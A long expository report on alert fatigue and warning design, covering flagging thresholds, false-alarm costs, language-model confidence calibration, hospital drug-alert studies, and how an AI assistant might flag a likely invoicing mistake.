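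Roulston and Smith reached a similar conclusion by assuming that people comply less when the warning threshold is lower. For a user with mild intolerance of false alarms and precautions that cost a hundredth of the loss, the best threshold was about 30 percent instead of 1 percent, and using it cut expected costs by more than half. They also found that a higher threshold saves less than 5 percent if confident forecasts are rare and users respond only to near-certainty, because those users ignore almost every warning anyway.

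In practice, the credibility cost would vary. Someone who already ignores most flags has little trust left to lose, and a correct flag may win some back. The model also treats all of a user's flags as equally believable. Roulston and Smith call the relationship between false alarms and compliance poorly understood. A designer would have to estimate K by watching how users respond as the number of false flags changes.

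*False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (K. Mackie, 2023), a briefing on public warnings, reports that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning. Repeated false alarms are more of a problem, though giving people information afterwards can make them more willing to accept those too. An AI assistant can explain a possible false alarm in advance, for example by showing the invoice that prompted its question.

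Being open about uncertainty may also help. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) had students choose 100 times between paying a fixed cost and risking a larger loss. Some saw only the probability of the loss, some only a recommendation, and some both. Students who saw only recommendations were more prone to the cry-wolf effect and less willing to depart from their usual choice when advised to. Recommendations were better at getting students to stick with that choice, and giving both captured most of the benefit of each. The loss occurred half the time on average, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react to a long run of 3 percent warnings.

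### Why designers still warn too much

A designer who bears none of the burden of a false alarm can treat C and K as zero. The rule then gives a threshold of zero, so the system warns about every possible mistake.

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) analyses this problem in bank reports of suspected money laundering. In the model, a bank sees a high or low signal and decides whether to report the transaction. The government can't see the signal, so it relies on the report alone to decide how hard to investigate. It fines the bank for not reporting a transaction that it later prosecutes, but never for reporting an innocent one.

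Small fines give the bank no reason to monitor its customers. With moderate fines, the bank monitors them and reports only the high signals, so the government knows where to look. If the fines are too large, the bank reports the low signals as well. The government then learns nothing from the reports, and a successful prosecution is no more likely than it would have been without them. Takáts concludes that fines can be too high even if the only aim is to catch more launderers.

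American data from the period fit the model. Fines by the agency that collects the reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, but prosecutions declined after peaking in 1999. This is weak evidence that over-reporting caused the decline. Prosecutors' priorities may have changed after the attacks of September 2001, and Takáts calls the evidence scattered.

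Pressure to report doesn't always produce useless reports. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared Italian banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities followed up, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. These banks may have been reporting too little before the inspections, in which case Takáts's model also predicts that more pressure would help.

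His proposed remedies include lower fines and a fee for each report. Every extra report makes the others less informative, and the fee would make the bank pay for that. The fee serves the same purpose as K in the assistant's rule, but K is only a number in a calculation unless someone makes the designer bear it.

The same incentives can affect which technology a bank chooses. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) compares language models with a conventional machine-learning system on a money-laundering benchmark. The conventional system missed 43 percent of the illicit transactions, but about 85 percent of its flags were correct. Most of the language models missed far fewer but flagged nearly three times as many transactions as were illicit, so at most about a third of their flags could have been correct. A bank penalized only for misses would prefer the language models, even if investigators found its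 reports unhelpful.

Companies that supply drug alerts to hospitals have a similar reason to warn too often. *Clinical decision support systems could be modified* reports that these suppliers sharply limit how far hospitals can change the alerts, because they fear liability if someone removes a warning that would have prevented an injury. An injured patient can point to the missing alert, but nobody can easily sue over many needless alerts that each take two seconds. Takáts notes the same imbalance in product warnings, where failing to mention a danger can lead to a lawsuit but adding a pointless warning has no obvious victim.

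The user may carry some of the legal risk too. Greenberg and Ridgely (2011), in *Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk*, suggest that excessive warnings could expose doctors to more malpractice claims. A doctor who overrides hundreds of mostly useless alerts leaves a record of each one, and a patient's lawyer could build a case on a single alert that was right. In *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability*, Ridgely and Greenberg examine this problem for drug interactions and call for an agreed list of clinically significant ones, which could give users some legal protection.

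AI companies' incentives are somewhat different because customers can abandon an irritating assistant more easily than a doctor can abandon the hospital's software. OpenAI let its code reviewer miss some bugs so that users wouldn't abandon it. But a missed mistake that costs a customer millions is more likely to make the news than a thousand needless questions.

### Can a model's stated confidence supply p?

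To use the rule, the assistant needs an estimate of p. Asking the model for one works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 5 percent of the instructions it rates as 5 percent likely to be wrong are wrong.

Language models have tended to be overconfident. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88 percent confidence and were right 79 percent of the time. One test asked models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to state the chance that the guess was close enough. When the guess had to be within a year, the stated chance was 34.2 percent, but the true figure was 9.6 percent. When it had to be within 20 years, the models were underconfident, at 80.5 percent against a true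 92.0 percent. Subtracting a fixed amount, such as nine points, from every stated confidence would not fix both errors.

In another test, which is closer to error-flagging, the researchers gave the models answers that someone else had produced, about half of them deliberately wrong, and asked how likely each was to be correct. The models overestimated these probabilities, and an assistant with this tendency would estimate p too low and miss mistakes. But the result may not carry over to a different mix of right and wrong cases. Far fewer than half of a bookkeeper's instructions are wrong, and the models that called correct database queries defective erred in the opposite direction.

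The models' confidence figures were also too coarse for thresholds this low. On the age test, 91.4 percent of the figures from models that did not reason at length before answering were multiples of 5 percent, as were 61.1 percent of those from reasoning models. An assistant that rounds to the nearest 5 percent would report both a 3 percent and a 7 percent chance of a mistake as 5 percent, although the bookkeeper's threshold of 5.3 percent lies between them.

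Some later models do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and compared their Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Guessing at random and claiming 25 percent confidence gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, was one of Google's newest. A designer therefore can't assume that a threshold will still work after a model upgrade. Brier scores also partly reflect how often a model is right, so they don't measure calibration alone.

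Besides being well calibrated, an assistant has to give higher probabilities of error to the instructions that are actually wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can achieve perfect calibration by always stating its average accuracy. If 1 percent of instructions contain a mistake, an assistant that gives every instruction a 1 percent chance of being wrong is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which ones to flag. With the original bar of just under 1 percent, it would flag all 1,000.

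A model's internal activity may indicate its accuracy better than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated internal signal of accuracy that was almost unrelated to stated confidence. The researchers improved the stated figures by reading this signal and adjusting the output to match. Small models seem to need such help most. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are right. The spread of probabilities over their possible next words separates right from wrong answers considerably better. Using these methods in full requires access to the model's internals.

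A company without that access can treat the model's stated confidence as a score and check it against results. If reviewers find that 2 percent of the instructions the model rated "10 percent likely to be wrong" contained a mistake, the company can use 2 percent as p. When mistakes are rare, reviewers have to check many instructions. In a sample of 100, a true rate of 1 percent produces one mistake on average and a rate of 3 percent produces three, a difference chance can easily hide. The company would also have to repeat the work whenever the model or the users changed.

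### Catastrophic mistakes

Suppose an instruction could cause a loss of 1,000,000 instead of 100, perhaps by erasing a company's only copy of its records. Even if the user heeds only one flag in ten and K is 4, the minimum probability that justifies a flag is about 1 in 20,000. Flags at that probability would still be worth sending, even though nearly all of them would be false alarms.

Keeping K at 4 is hard to defend here, though, because a false flag about a catastrophic mistake may make the user ignore a correct one later. The harm from lost credibility, K, then grows with the loss, B. We can write this as K = kB, where k is the fall in the chance that she heeds a later flag, multiplied by the number of real catastrophic mistakes the assistant can expect to flag in future. As B grows, the bar for flagging now levels off at k ÷ (h + k) instead of falling to zero.

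If each false flag lowers the chance that the user heeds a later one by one percentage point, and the assistant can expect to flag 0.1 real catastrophic mistakes in future, k is 0.001. For a user who heeds half of these flags, the bar levels off at about 0.2 percent, or 1 in 500. These numbers are invented too, but they show why the bar can stay low even though false flags reduce trust. Few people will ever give more than one instruction that would ruin their company, so catching this one matters more than preserving trust for another. Someone who runs dangerous operations every day has more to lose from false flags and needs a higher bar.

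At this level both p and B are guesses. A company would have to review thousands of instructions to tell a 1 in 500 chance from a 1 in 5,000 chance, and almost any instruction could lead to disaster if enough else went wrong. If the assistant decides for itself what counts as catastrophic, the category can grow to cover ordinary work, as Penda's red alerts did when they appeared in nearly half of visits. A designer can limit this by basing the low threshold for flagging on facts the assistant can check, such as whether a backup exists or how much money will leave the account.

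## How should a high-stakes warning differ from an ordinary one?

A low threshold for flagging catastrophic mistakes does little good if the bookkeeper can't tell a flag about a ruinous payment from one about a misspelt street name. If the two look alike, she will probably give both the attention her average flag deserves. Designers have tried to distinguish serious warnings by grading their severity, sending them to someone else, blocking the action, or making the user deal with the crucial detail before continuing.

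### Grading alerts by severity

*Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals in the same city and organisation. One hospital's software sorted drug-interaction alerts into tiers and treated each tier differently, while the other's did not. A slide titled *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates* gives the share of alerts that doctors accepted.

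| Severity of the interaction | Hospital with tiers | Hospital without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (most severe) | 100% | 34% |
| Level 2 | 29% | 11% |

The 100 percent figure for level 1 doesn't measure doctors' attention, because the tiered hospital used a hard stop that they could not override. The level 2 figures are more informative. Doctors at the tiered hospital accepted almost three times as large a share of these alerts, and the slide suggests that they were less fatigued because fewer alerts interrupted them.

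That explanation is plausible, but the researchers compared hospitals that already differed instead of assigning tiers at random. Doctors at one hospital may have had different patients, different habits, or managers who took alerts more seriously. Even if the tiers caused the difference, the comparison can't show whether it helped to grade the alerts or only to interrupt doctors less often. It also measures how often doctors accepted alerts, but not how often they were right to.

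A severity label becomes less effective if software uses it too freely, as with Penda's red alerts. At one large teaching hospital, doctors received 38,409 "very severe" interaction alerts between 2019 and 2021 and overrode 88.2 percent of them, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Almost half of the alerts were for one combination of two kinds of blood thinner. The software produced false alarms because it checked for interacting drugs over too long a period and ignored facts about the patient, such as heart measurements. The "very severe" label was based on how dangerous a combination could be, regardless of the risk to the particular patient.

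### Showing how likely the danger is

An alarm can also be graded by probability. In 1988 the psychologist Robert Sorkin and his colleagues proposed "likelihood alarm displays", which show the operator how probable the danger is instead of just sounding or staying silent. The operator can then respond immediately to a near-certain problem and finish the current task before looking into a doubtful one.

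The evidence from hospitals for grading warnings by likelihood is thin. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) says that alarms graded by likelihood or severity seem to have been well received in prescribing software, but the study it cites, by Paterno and colleagues, graded alerts by severity. The better evidence comes from experiments outside medicine, such as Bolton and Katok's, in which students who saw both a probability and a recommendation got most of the benefit of each.

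Grading the warnings could help the bookkeeper in the earlier example, who had 10 suspicious payments and 100 slightly odd ones. Flagging all 110 in the same way did half as much good as flagging only the 10. Suppose the assistant instead interrupts her about the 10 and puts the other 100 in a list to skim at the end of the day. If a needless line in the list wastes a tenth as much time as a needless interruption, and she catches one in five of the list's 3 real mistakes, the list prevents losses of 60 and wastes time worth about 10. The total benefit rises from 445, for flagging only the 10, to about 495. These numbers are invented too, and the gain disappears if a dull list makes her trust the interruptions less.

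A warning should state separately how likely an error is and how serious it would be. A misspelt heading is almost certainly a mistake but hardly matters. A payment to a new bank account is probably fine but could lose the firm a lot of money. A label such as "high risk" could mean either that an error is likely or that it would be serious. Since models' stated confidence is often unreliable, an assistant may do better to show the evidence for its doubt than to give a percentage.

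### Sending the alert to someone else

Hussain and colleagues reviewed 39 studies of medication alerts to see which designs made prescribers more likely to change an order. They left out hard stops, which take away most of the prescriber's choice. In the 22 studies that also counted changes made after closing an alert, prescribers accepted an average of 39 percent of pop-up alerts and 62 percent of advice that reached them in other ways. The alternative that seemed to help was sending the alert to a pharmacist, who could then advise the prescriber.

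Severity tiers, one-click buttons for correcting the order, and requiring a reason for each override did not appear to raise acceptance of warnings. Hussain and colleagues also note that in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, when doctors gave monitoring as their reason for an override, reviewers found evidence of monitoring in only 36 percent of cases.

The result for tiers contradicts the two-hospital comparison less directly than it seems to. The review measured acceptance across a whole alert system and excluded studies that changed the whole system but reported only the most urgent alerts. A system could draw more attention to its severe alerts by making the mild ones easy to ignore, and its average acceptance rate might not change.

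The advantage of using pharmacists is also less clear than the percentages suggest. Only seven of the 22 studies tested an alternative to pop-ups, and four of those used pharmacists, mostly for antibiotics and doses for patients with weak kidneys. Hussain and colleagues suggest that prescribers respond better to a polite colleague with relevant expertise, but also that pharmacists filter out irrelevant alerts. If pharmacists did filter the alerts, prescribers were accepting better advice, and pop-ups with the same advice might have done better too.

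At the teaching hospital with the "very severe" alerts, pharmacists reviewed overrides and made a recommendation in 3.2 percent of them. Prescribers accepted 79.2 percent of these recommendations, even though they had already dismissed the software's alert. But the pharmacists had to review about 40 overrides for each recommendation that a prescriber accepted. A firm could likewise have its assistant send doubtful payments to someone whose job is to check them, as Facebook sends most of Zoncolan's alarms to security engineers, but this is worth the salary only if the mistakes are expensive.

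### Blocking the action

In 2006, two University of Pennsylvania hospitals began a randomised trial of an alert that was nearly a hard stop. The alert warned against prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, with Septra, the antibiotic in the San Francisco overdose. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists at the university's main hospital already phoned clinicians who ordered the two together, but some clinicians went ahead anyway.

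*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a study that assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to either the new alert or the usual phone call. The alert blocked the order and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. To go ahead, the clinician had to phone the pharmacy or enter that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians used the pneumonia exception for only seven alerts.

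The alert appeared 194 times, and the control group would have seen it 148 times. The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not re-order the drug within ten minutes. By that measure, 57 percent of responses succeeded with the alert and 13.5 percent without it. The ten-minute limit may have exaggerated the gap, because a pharmacist's phone call could have changed a clinician's mind later. The success rate was highest in the first three months and then fell steadily, but it was still above the control group's at the end. Even an alert that blocks the order can apparently become less effective over time if clinicians have a way round it.

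The alert also delayed or prevented treatment that patients needed. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and clinicians failed to give a critically ill patient an appropriate preventive course. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. The alerts concerned 52 patients, so if these four were among them, the alert disrupted necessary treatment for about one in thirteen. The university's ethics board had at first been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical. Although the four patients' records showed no infection or clot caused by the delays, the board judged the risk serious enough to end the trial early.

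The trial doesn't show that the alert did more harm than good. To judge that, the researchers would have had to count injuries in the records of patients who received both drugs. The alert's wording may have caused some of the trouble. The alert told a doctor ordering warfarin for a patient on the antibiotic to stop the antibiotic, and made no exception for a patient who urgently needed warfarin.

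Other hard stops have done better. In *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018) found that patients' health improved in 79 percent of the studies that measured it, and that the way clinicians delivered care improved in 88 percent of the studies that measured that. Hard stops worked better than soft stops, which the user can dismiss alone, in three of the four studies that compared them. Eleven studies reported unintended consequences. More studies may have had them, because delays are easy to miss unless someone looks for them, as the Pennsylvania researchers did every month.

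According to TechTarget, one study in the review reported that staff accepted its hard stops, probably because they appeared rarely. Powers and colleagues also warned that hard stops were more likely to cause problems if designers hadn't tested them with users. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom said hospitals should use hard stops "extremely judiciously", where there is no alternative. His example was a doctor prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

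Almost no doctor would have a good reason to place that order, and a pregnant patient can safely wait for her acne treatment. The combination of warfarin and Septra meets neither condition, because some patients need both drugs and a delay can be dangerous. The two conditions seem a sensible guide for an AI assistant, although nobody has tested them in that setting.

### Making people deal with the crucial detail

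A designer can also require people to interact with the key information before they continue. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested this on people who thought they had been hired to review online games. One game seemed to need a software update, and a box that looked like a Windows message asked whether to install it. The publisher was listed as "Microsoft Corporation" for some participants and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" for others. In all, 2,277 people saw a version of the box.

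The table gives the results for five versions. The last column counts people who installed the suspicious software and later failed to pick out its publisher from a list.

| Version of the box | Installed "Microsoft" | Installed "Miicr0s0ft" | Installed "Miicr0s0ft" without identifying the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63% | 61% | 51% |
| Publisher in yellow on black | 65% | 39% | 32% |
| User must move the mouse across the publisher's name | 56% | 36% | 26% |
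| Moving highlight and a five-second wait | 60% | 31% | 15% |
| User must type the publisher's name | 60% | 32% | 8% |

With the ordinary box, people installed the suspicious software almost as often as the genuine update. Having to type the name halved the suspicious installations and barely affected the genuine ones. A version that only added a second box asking people to check the publisher did relatively poorly, with 55 percent of people still installing the suspicious software. That counts against following one "Are you sure?" with another. Google had no comparable evidence that its redesigned certificate warning improved people's judgment.

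Noticing the detail did not always stop people. Of the 31 people who typed the suspicious name and installed the software anyway, 23 could identify the publisher afterwards. In pilot tests, people who did this had read the warning but didn't think it applied to them, often saying they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

Delay is not useful in itself either. In a second experiment, with 573 people, the box asked for permission to store a website cookie or, in the suspicious version, to access every file on the computer. When the researchers lengthened the wait from five to ten seconds, people granted fewer dangerous requests, but they also granted fewer harmless ones, by about the same amount. The sample was small. Only the typing version did significantly better than the ordinary box, and only when the researchers excluded people who knew what they were granting.

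All of these people saw the warning once. The same researchers also ran the experiments in which people answered one box repeatedly before its text changed. In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues report that repetition made people much less likely to respond to the change in an ordinary box, but not in the two versions that made them type the changed line or move the mouse across it. The yellow highlight had worked well when people first saw it, but in the group's earlier repetition experiment it became less effective, as the ordinary box did.

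Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, report that people became quicker at the mouse movement with practice, but typing stayed slow. The original researchers therefore recommended the mouse movement. They had thought typing might suit decisions where a mistake would be especially serious.

Participants in those experiments lost nothing by ignoring the changed text. Busse and colleagues added a small bonus for each warning that people correctly clicked through, and took away the accumulated bonus if they ignored one that mattered. Everyone received the full amount afterwards. The 1,236 participants made fewer mistakes when they had money to lose, and larger bonuses had a bigger effect. Losing the bonus once also made people slightly more careful, at least for a short time. Experiments without stakes may therefore make people look more careless than they would be at work.

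But the participants' only task was to answer the boxes, and it lasted minutes. Nobody knows how long changing a warning's appearance holds attention, and someone who moves the mouse across a line every day for a year may likewise learn to do it without reading. That is a reason to save forced interaction for rare, serious cases. The interaction also has to involve the fact in question, because typing "CONFIRM" would slow the bookkeeper down without drawing her attention to the amount.

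### An assistant sends the invoices

Suppose a firm asks its assistant on 2 November to send the monthly invoices to 300 customers. The assistant notices three oddities. The firm's records show that it already billed all 300 customers for September on 1 October.

| What the assistant finds | What could go wrong | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| The heading says "Invocie" | The firm looks careless | Corrects it and says so afterwards |
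| The attachments are called "final2_new" | Very little, if the contents are right | Checks the contents, leaves the name alone and mentions it afterwards |
| The billing month is September | Every customer gets a second bill for September | Asks before sending anything |

The heading has only one plausible meaning, and the firm can easily reverse the correction in its template. If the firm has told the assistant not to edit documents, the assistant should leave the heading unchanged and mention it in the same closing note. The file name is different because someone may have chosen it on purpose, or another program may rely on it. The assistant can open the attachments to check whether they are the right ones without troubling anybody.

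The billing month justifies an interruption because the assistant can't take back 300 emails, and some customers will pay before they notice. The flag could read:

> I haven't sent the invoices. The billing month is September, and you billed all 300 customers for September on 1 October. Sending these would bill them again, for about $180,000 in total. Shall I change the month to October and send those invoices?

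The warning gives a specific fact, the date of the earlier bills, which the user can check in a few seconds. It also states the consequence, so she can see why the date matters. The people who knowingly installed "Miicr0s0ft" software seem not to have understood the consequence of their choice. The user can accept the easiest correction with one word, and if she says "yes" without reading, she sends the October invoices, which are due anyway. To bill for September again, she has to name the month herself, which makes her think about the detail in doubt before taking the riskier option. Chrome's redesign also made the safe choice easier.

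This message leaves out the heading and the file name because a warfarin study that Ancker and colleagues cite linked wrong overrides to minor alerts appearing at the same time.

Some of these choices have better evidence than others. Randomised trials support alerts that interrupt prescribers, but *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found no such trials of passive alerts, although every study of them reported a benefit. The closing note about the heading therefore has weaker support than the question about the month. Requiring the user to name the month is an inference from computer dialogs that people used for a few minutes. The case for spelling out the consequence is weaker still. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested a line saying that the program was too new for antivirus software to recognise, and it did relatively poorly. None of these studies tested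 an AI assistant that questions its instructions.

The user can still send the September invoices on her own authority, so the flag is not a hard stop. The firm may have a good reason to send them, for instance if the first batch never arrived. The firm could require a second person's approval above a certain sum, but then someone would have to be available to give it.

The assistant also has to decide what to do if nobody answers. Holding the invoices for a day does the firm little harm, but holding the payroll for a day could leave staff unable to pay their rent, much as the Pennsylvania alert left patients without drugs they needed. An assistant that runs the payroll should therefore check it a day or two early, while someone still has time to reply.

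## How are needless warnings found and removed?

A bookkeeper is more likely to read her assistant's question about double billing if it hasn't asked ten pointless ones the same morning. To find needless warnings, a hospital or developer logs every alert and what the user did next. Experts then review a sample of cases to judge whether each alert was right and whether the user responded correctly. The log also shows which alerts account for most of the overrides. The hospital or developer can delete these alerts, narrow the conditions that trigger them, or move them to another person or a later step. Afterwards, it has to watch for errors that the old alerts would have caught.

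A few alerts often account for a large share of overrides. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 kinds of interruptive alert at the Mayo Clinic, excluding drug-interaction and allergy alerts. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. The largest contributor prompted staff to verify which drugs a patient had been taking before admission. It appeared 303,166 times in six months, and users took no action 99 percent of the time. Pharmacists and physicians share this task, and the alert appeared when a physician opened the list before the pharmacist had finished.

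A panel of more than thirty specialists reviewed eight of the eleven alerts and found that four existed to meet regulations, so the hospital couldn't simply delete them. Overrides of another alert, about isolation precautions for infectious patients, rose sharply in April 2023. Technical staff found no fault in the alert's logic, and the log didn't show why overrides had risen, but interviews revealed that the hospital had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks at about that time.

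Experts also need to judge separately whether an alert is medically correct and whether it matters for this patient. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that most alerts in one system were correct but many were irrelevant to the patient. Alerts that are correct but irrelevant need narrower conditions. The seriousness of the error matters too. One clinician interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* said that false positives were tolerable "for things that are more serious".

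### Vanderbilt's Clickbusters programme

In 2020, Vanderbilt University Medical Center held a contest to prune its alerts. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the hospital had 419 alerts, which appeared 488,425 times a week, and that users accepted them 1.5 percent of the time. The organisers sorted the alerts into 141 groups and ranked the groups by burden, calculated as the number of weekly alerts plus ten times the number of overridden interruptive alerts. The flu vaccination group, for example, scored 39,740 + 10 × 6,681 = 106,550. Participants earned more points for burdensome and complicated alerts, and the winners received a trophy and a gift card.

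Each participant in Vanderbilt University Medical Center's Clickbusters programme chose an alert and followed ten steps. They studied the alert's logic, acceptance figures and history of changes. They also read a sample of cases and override comments, and emailed the people who saw the alert most. After checking the medical evidence, they decided whether the alert should exist and how to improve it, and discussed their ideas with the staff responsible. Finally, they changed the alert in a development copy of the software, tested and released it, and evaluated the result. Participants couldn't remove an alert on their own authority. Programme sponsors or clinical committees decided on the recommended changes, according to the medical center's *VUMC Clickbusters program helps reduce EHR alerts* (2022).

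In two rounds of about three months, 24 participants reviewed 84 alerts. They left 32 unchanged, modified 42 and switched off 10. Weekly alert appearances fell by 71,227, or 15.43 percent. More than half of that reduction came from switching off one alert about chronic care management, which a primary care doctor had reviewed. The second round covered nearly twice as many alerts as the first but reduced weekly appearances by less than half as much, perhaps because the easiest reduction had already been made.

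The total is somewhat uncertain because the pandemic was changing hospital work at the same time. McCoy and colleagues adjusted for this using alerts that nobody had modified. If those appeared 20 percent less often, the team credited the programme with 80 percent of the drop in the modified alerts. This is correct for an alert that was switched off, but it overstates the programme's effect on one that still appears. For example, with the same 20 percent decline, an alert that fell from 1,000 appearances to 500 would have fallen to 800 anyway, so the programme removed 300 appearances, but this method counts 400.

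Only about 9 percent of the original alerts were interruptive, so the reduction in the total doesn't show how many fewer interruptions staff had. The published results also don't show whether staff paid more attention to the remaining alerts, or whether they missed errors that a deleted alert would have caught.

Hospitals can often improve an alert without deleting it. One Clickbusters participant replaced a pop-up about high blood pressure in children with a mark beside the reading in the patient's chart. Hospitals can also stop an alert from repeating too soon. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* looked at warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they process these drugs. Clinicians became more likely to override an alert each time it repeated, but were more likely to accept it if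 at least 409 days had passed between prescriptions. The paper suggests letting clinicians "snooze" the alert for a year.

### Reading the override comments

Many systems let users type a comment when they override an alert. Hospitals keep these comments mainly for audits, so if a doctor types that an alert is broken, nobody may read it. At Partners HealthCare in Boston, a student happened to notice that some of the comments were very angry. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) checked in *Cranky comments* whether angry comments pointed to real faults in the alerts.

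Of the 282 alert rules active over nearly two years, 120 had at least ten comments. The team read up to 50 comments on each of these and checked them against patients' records. They found that 62 rules were broken and another 13 didn't account for important information in the chart. A rule counted as broken if it had fired even once against its own logic, which means many of the 62 may have worked most of the time. But the team didn't investigate rules with fewer than ten comments, and some of those were probably broken too.

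One rule issued an alert when a patient taking the heart drug digoxin had low potassium or no recent potassium test. It also fired when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed", which describes a damaged blood sample, instead of a number. After the hospital fixed this, the rule's alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week. Another rule recommended a beta blocker for patients who were already taking one called carvedilol, because the drug database put carvedilol in a separate class. One doctor commented on this alert, "you are stupid". An override rate could have shown that doctors rejected these alerts, but their comments also helped the team find the faults.

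A hospital with too many comments to read can start with the angriest. Aaron and colleagues listed words and punctuation that suggested annoyance, then ranked the rules by how often their comments contained any of these. Of the top 20 rules, 16 had a fault, compared with about 12 of 20 chosen at random. A simple machine-learning classifier found 17, and ranking rules by how often people commented found only 8. The hospital group decided its staff could read every comment, and now emails the comments to the responsible team each day.

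Override comments help identify needless warnings only if people write something useful. At two Saudi hospitals, users typed text for less than 0.5 percent of overrides, and 68 percent of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC", according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, users commented more often, leaving 98 comments on 1,243 alerts about blood pressure in kidney disease. Some wrote that another doctor was responsible, which suggests sending the alert to someone else. Others wrote that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug, which suggests checking the chart for past reactions.

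When an alert stops appearing by mistake, nobody can comment on it. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, found such failures particularly hard to detect. They can happen when a software upgrade changes a code or someone disables a rule by accident. A hospital could catch some of them by regularly entering known errors for a fictitious patient and checking that the right alerts appear.

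### Filters that learn from past responses

Reviewing alerts by hand is slow, so in *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) trained a model on nearly 3 million Vanderbilt alerts to predict whether a user would accept each one. The model used 2,689 features, such as the patient's diagnoses and the user's department. They then extracted simple rules from its predictions. For instance, if users rarely accepted a breast cancer screening alert for patients in hospice care, the suggested change was to stop showing it for those patients.

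The method produced 1,727 suggestions. Of these, 76 fully or partly matched changes that Vanderbilt had made by hand, and clinicians endorsed another 20. Those 96 would have removed 9.3 percent of the alerts. About 92 percent of this reduction came from two alerts, one telling staff to mark an arriving patient as in bed and the other about the drugs a patient took at home. Reviewers confirmed only about one suggestion in 18 as helpful, so the method creates a lot of checking work. That ratio may understate the method's usefulness, because by 2023 Vanderbilt no longer showed alerts in 702 of the situations the suggestions covered. The study used old records, so the effect on patients is unknown.

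Some of the rejected suggestions were dangerous. Staff in one behavioural health department seldom accepted an alert about patients at risk of suicide, so the method suggested hiding it from them. Clinicians objected that a user's department didn't affect whether the alert was appropriate, and thought these staff might need retraining.

A filter trained on past responses learns which alerts people accept, but people may reject alerts that are right. Of every 100 kidney alerts, the doctors in Nanji's outpatient study overrode 78, about 69 of them wrongly. A filter that hid all 78 would match the doctors' behaviour perfectly but hide about 69 useful warnings. The mistake would be hard to correct later because nobody can respond to a hidden alert, so the log would contain no new evidence about it.

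On past records, an earlier filter from Liu's group could have hidden 294,871 medication alerts, or 54.1 percent, including only 430 that users had accepted. But counting only accepted alerts can understate the loss, because it leaves out useful alerts that users wrongly overrode. If 1 percent of the other hidden alerts were useful, the filter would have hidden about 2,900 more alerts about real problems.

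*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that filters trained on user responses may perpetuate poor decisions. To avoid this, a developer can train the filter on experts' judgments or use facts about the patient. The paper takes the second approach and looks for evidence that a patient has already taken a drug safely. Unlike a doctor's habit of dismissing allergy alerts, that evidence is a good reason to hide one.

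### Language models as filters

A language model could find such evidence in clinical notes, which a fixed rule can't easily read. But according to the same paper on allergy alerts, earlier studies of language models had not used individual patients' data to decide which alerts to hide. *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support*, for example, looked for ways to improve the rules behind seven of Vanderbilt's alerts.

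Language models have gone further in filtering the findings of code-checking tools. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) compared several such filters at the Chinese technology company Tencent and found that the best removed 94 to 98 percent of false positives. That figure should be judged alongside the number of real bugs the filter discards, since a filter that discarded every finding would remove 100 percent of false positives.

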